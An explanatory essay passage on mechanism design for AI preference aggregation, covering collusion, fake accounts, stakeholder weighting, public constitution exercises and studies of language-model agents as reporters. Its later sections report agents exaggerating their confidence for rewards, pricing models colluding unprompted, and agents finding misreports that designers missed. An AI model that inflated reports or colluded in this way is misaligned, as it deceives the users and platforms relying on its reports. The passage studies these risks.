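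Many deployed systems also keep learning from feedback that takes little effort to give. Ana could demonstrate x honestly for a month and then press "thumbs down" whenever she disliked the machine's choice, exaggerating without penalty. Her earlier demonstrations would not discourage this.

A designer can reduce the damage by capping the influence of later feedback. If Ana's feedback can shift at most 5 per cent of the probability from one option to another, she can gain at most 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.02 per decision by lying. But the cap also slows the machine's response when she really changes her mind.

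### People who lie together

Strategyproofness rules out gains from lying alone. Under the VCG mechanism, which charges people for the loss they cause others, Ana and Ben can gain by lying together. Suppose both report (0, 1, 0) while Chi is honest:

| | Everyone is honest | Ana and Ben both report (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | x | y |
| Ana's utility after payment | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Ben's utility after payment | 0.30 | 0.40 |
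| Chi's utility after payment | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Group welfare before payments | 1.10 | 0.85 |

Each liar avoids a charge because the other also lies. If Ana lied alone, y would win, but she would pay 0.5 and end up with −0.1. If Ben lied alone, he would pay 0.35 and end up with only 0.05. When both lie, y would win even if either one were left out, so neither pays. The pact requires some trust, because either could go back to telling the truth at no loss and leave the other to pay.

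The median is much harder for a group to manipulate. In the kitchen example, where Ben, Chi and Ana want 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, raising the median requires a false report from Ben or Chi, and lowering it requires one from Chi or Ana. In each case, both of the people named would dislike the result. Any coalition that can move the median therefore includes someone who loses, though Ana could still pay Chi to report a higher number.

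Costly demonstrations also resist coalitions if β is above the general threshold, which applies whatever a person's partners do. Bribes can remove this protection too.

Some pacts help everyone. Suppose the machine picks Dan or Eve at random and orders the dish that person names. If both are honest, it orders curry or sushi, and each gets 0.3 on average. If they agree to name pizza, each gets 0.4. But Dan can raise his average to 0.5 by naming curry while Eve still names pizza, and Eve has the same incentive to name sushi. A designer who stopped all coordination would prevent this compromise along with the harmful pact between Ana and Ben.

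### One person with several accounts

If a machine draws one of ten people at random and follows their choice, each has a 1/10 chance of deciding. Someone who opens a second account raises their chance to 2/11, or about 18 per cent. With ten accounts, their chance is 10/19, or about 53 per cent. Reporting true preferences is still the best policy for each account, but the person has gained influence without misreporting their preferences.

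Under VCG, Ana can open a second account and collude with herself. If both accounts report (1, 0, 0), x would still win if one of them were removed, so her charge falls from 0.35 to zero. Under the median rule, if Ana has three accounts that each report 0.6, they outnumber Ben and Chi, and she gets the kitchen time she wants.

A mechanism is Sybil-proof, or false-name-proof, if nobody gains by creating extra identities. *On the optimality of Shapley mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (2023) explains that truthful mechanisms may not be Sybil-proof where people act under pseudonyms, as on a blockchain. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) lists studies of the problem in auctions, voting, matching and data sharing for machine learning.

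*On Sybil-proof Mechanisms* (2024) gives a counterpart to the revelation principle for mechanisms that treat all participants alike. If such a mechanism achieves some goal when bidders may use false identities, a Sybil-proof direct mechanism can achieve the same goal. A designer therefore gains nothing from more elaborate rules that make fake accounts part of the game's strategy.

For a vote between two options, one Sybil-proof rule picks an option if every account votes for it and otherwise tosses a coin, so a second vote for the same option never changes the result. But the rule is nearly useless for large groups, because one dissenter among a million people forces a coin toss.

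Costly demonstrations don't deter duplicate accounts either. Ana enjoys showing x, so a second honest demonstration could benefit her twice. The practical remedy is to check that each account belongs to a different person, which requires evidence from outside the mechanism and may deter people who want to stay anonymous.

### Who counts, and for how much?

No rule can protect someone whose preferences it never receives. With honest reports, the adding machine's choice depends on which people it asks:

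| People asked | Winner | Total utility for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Chi | x | 1.10 |
| Ana and Chi | x | 1.10 |
| Ben and Chi | z | 1.05 |
| Ana and Ben | x or y, tied | 1.10 or 0.85 |

When a developer can't ask everyone an AI system will affect, Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing a representative sample, letting stakeholders elect representatives, or letting people delegate their say. Sampling can miss small groups. A random sample of 20 people has a 36 per cent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population. Quotas can fix this, but only for groups the organisers know about.

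*Representative Social Choice* (2024) studies how well decisions based on a sample of people and issues carry over to a whole population. It leaves incentive compatibility to future work, so it doesn't show whether the people in the sample would answer honestly.

Conitzer and colleagues add that small children and animals might need dedicated representatives. Strategyproofness gives a representative a reason to report their own preferences, not those of the child they speak for. Making the representative serve the child is a separate problem, and the mechanism can't solve it by checking the report if nobody can find out what the child wants.

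The weights matter as much as the list of people. In the running example, raising Chi's weight from 1 to 1.15 is enough to make z beat x. Random dictatorship remains strategyproof for any weights set in advance, even if participants don't know them, so strategyproofness can't determine which weights are fair. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that these choices "concentrate power in whoever sets them". They also point out that ordinary RLHF already sets weights implicitly, through who joins the labeler pool.

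One protection is a floor, or minimum benefit, for each person. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' chatbot data, some people would be worse off than with a coin toss under each of the welfare-maximising model, ordinary RLHF and random dictatorship. A floor prevents this by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. This lowers the average benefit, mainly because a few people's floors conflict with what others want. But if the machine learns about harm from people's reports, the floor gives them a new reason to exaggerate, as Chi did with the egalitarian machine.

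Whoever chooses the voting rule can decide the outcome without changing any weights. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

From the same honest ballots, the Borda count picks C, instant runoff picks A, and ranked pairs picks B. Ranked pairs starts from majority contests and, when the majority victories form a cycle, drops the narrowest one, which here is A's win over B by 12 votes to 11.

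### Asking the public

AI companies have tried asking the public directly. Anthropic uses a list of principles, or "constitution", to guide its chatbot's training. Its researchers wrote the first one in what they called a "fairly ad-hoc way". Conitzer and colleagues cite later exercises by Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of a more principled approach. In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform for finding agreement.

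This format leaves some room for strategy. If the organisers keep only a limited number of popular principles, a participant can vote against one they mildly support to make room for one they care about more. Polis also sorts people into opinion groups by their votes, and it measures consensus across groups by multiplying the groups' agreement rates. With groups of 90 and 10 people, one vote changes the agreement rate by about 1 percentage point in the larger group and 10 points in the smaller one. Someone could therefore gain influence on the questions they care about by voting like the smaller group on the rest.

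These possible reasons to misreport don't show that anyone did. One vote among 1,000 people rarely changes a result, and an ordinary participant would struggle to predict how the platform would group them. An organised campaign would have more to gain, especially in an exercise open to anyone with a link.

### AI agents that report for people

People may increasingly have AI agents report their preferences for them, since agents can read long rules without getting bored. Under a strategyproof mechanism, an agent can serve its user by reporting the user's preferences accurately, but under a manipulable rule, it can sometimes serve the user better by misreporting them. In the earlier plurality vote, for example, an agent acting purely for Ana should vote for y instead of x.

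Language models don't always bid their true value when that is the best strategy. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in sealed-bid auctions where the winner paid the second-highest bid. The item was worth between $0 and $49 to each bidder, and the models underbid by $0.50 to $5.30 on average, whereas people in such experiments tend to overbid. The models' written plans often used reasoning suited to a different auction, where bidders should bid below their value because winners pay their own bids.

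The remedies that help people also helped these models. A rising clock reduced the average underbid to between $0.10 and $1.20. In a school-choice task with deferred acceptance, the models put 4.2 per cent of school pairs in the wrong order. Briefly explaining that a rejected application only moves to the next choice cut this to 0.2 per cent. Asking the models to think about their opponents made their bids worse.

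A user's self-description could also distort an agent's reports. When Zhu and colleagues told the models to be risk-averse, the error in school rankings rose to about 19 per cent, although caution gives a student no reason to misreport under deferred acceptance. More capable models already played almost truthfully. In the auctions, a newer group of models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, explained why honest bidding was safe in about 45 per cent of their plans, compared with 2.7 per cent for the older models.

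In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents preferences over jobs, high schools or nurseries. The agents reported honestly under deferred acceptance much more often than people in a comparable experiment, where the rate was 45 to 55 per cent. But top trading cycles, which is strategyproof, didn't always produce more honest reports than a modified form of deferred acceptance that isn't, so strategyproofness alone didn't explain the agents' honesty.

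The agents still did better with a mechanism than without one. In every setting that Hoshino and colleagues tested, deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86 per cent of runs, meaning that no two agents would both have preferred each other to their assigned matches. When agents negotiated freely in randomly assigned pairs, the results were stable in no more than 60 per cent of runs in any setting. In both this study and the one by Zhu and colleagues, the agents received their preferences in advance, so neither study tested whether an agent can learn accurately what its user wants.

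*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for testing whether language models can find profitable lies. It contains 600 small elections, half of which offer one voter a profitable lie, and a program checks every possible ballot. The paper reports no language-model results. Its only baseline finding is that a random ballot succeeds in 22 per cent of the elections where a profitable lie exists, which is a minimum for language models to beat in later tests.

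Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that language models exaggerate when their reports bring rewards. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, they asked agents how likely their contributions were to be relevant to a task. When the prompt said that the most confident agents would be selected and rewarded, the agents raised their reported confidence by an average of 0.218, and 95.8 per cent of the eligible agents crossed the cut-off for selection.

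A proper scoring rule, which rewards accurate probabilities, reduced the average exaggeration to 0.07, but 51.6 per cent of eligible agents still crossed the cut-off. This happens because a small lie can win a large prize. Suppose an agent is 60 per cent sure and needs to report 70 per cent to be selected. If the penalty is the square of the exaggeration, the agent loses 0.01 by lying, so lying is worthwhile if the prize for being selected is above 0.01.

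Zhou and colleagues propose a mechanism that cancels the prize, charges agents for displacing others as VCG does, and scores their accuracy through random audits. If the platform audits one report in ten, it multiplies each audited score by ten to keep the average incentive unchanged. When agents used a tool that calculated the payoff from each possible report, 75.3 per cent of eligible agents crossed the cut-off under the scoring rule alone, compared with 0.8 per cent under the full mechanism.

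The proof assumes that the platform knows exactly how much selection is worth to each agent, that agents care only about their average payoff in the current round, and that audits reveal the truth. If even a small part of the benefit of selection is left uncancelled, agents near the cut-off can have a reason to exaggerate again. The mechanism also elicits beliefs about facts rather than preferences. An audit can establish whether a document was relevant, but not whether Chi really values z at 0.65.

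Agents may also coordinate without an explicit pact. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes research in which language models that set prices charged more than competitive prices without being told to collude. That research was about pricing, not preference reporting, but VCG is vulnerable to the same kind of coordination. If Ana and Ben used copies of the same model, both copies might work out that reporting (0, 1, 0) is advantageous when the other does the same.

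Capable agents could also expose weaknesses in mechanisms that were trained to discourage lying but not proved to do so. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews neural networks that learn auction rules from data. During training, a search looks for the most profitable misreport, and the network learns to make that gain small. If the search misses a more profitable one, the mechanism can appear honest when it isn't. Its honesty can also fail when people's preferences differ from the training data. Some designs build honesty into the network's structure, and researchers can verify others after training in restricted settings. For the rest, the evidence of honesty depends on how thorough the search was, and a user's agent may search more thoroughly than the designer did.
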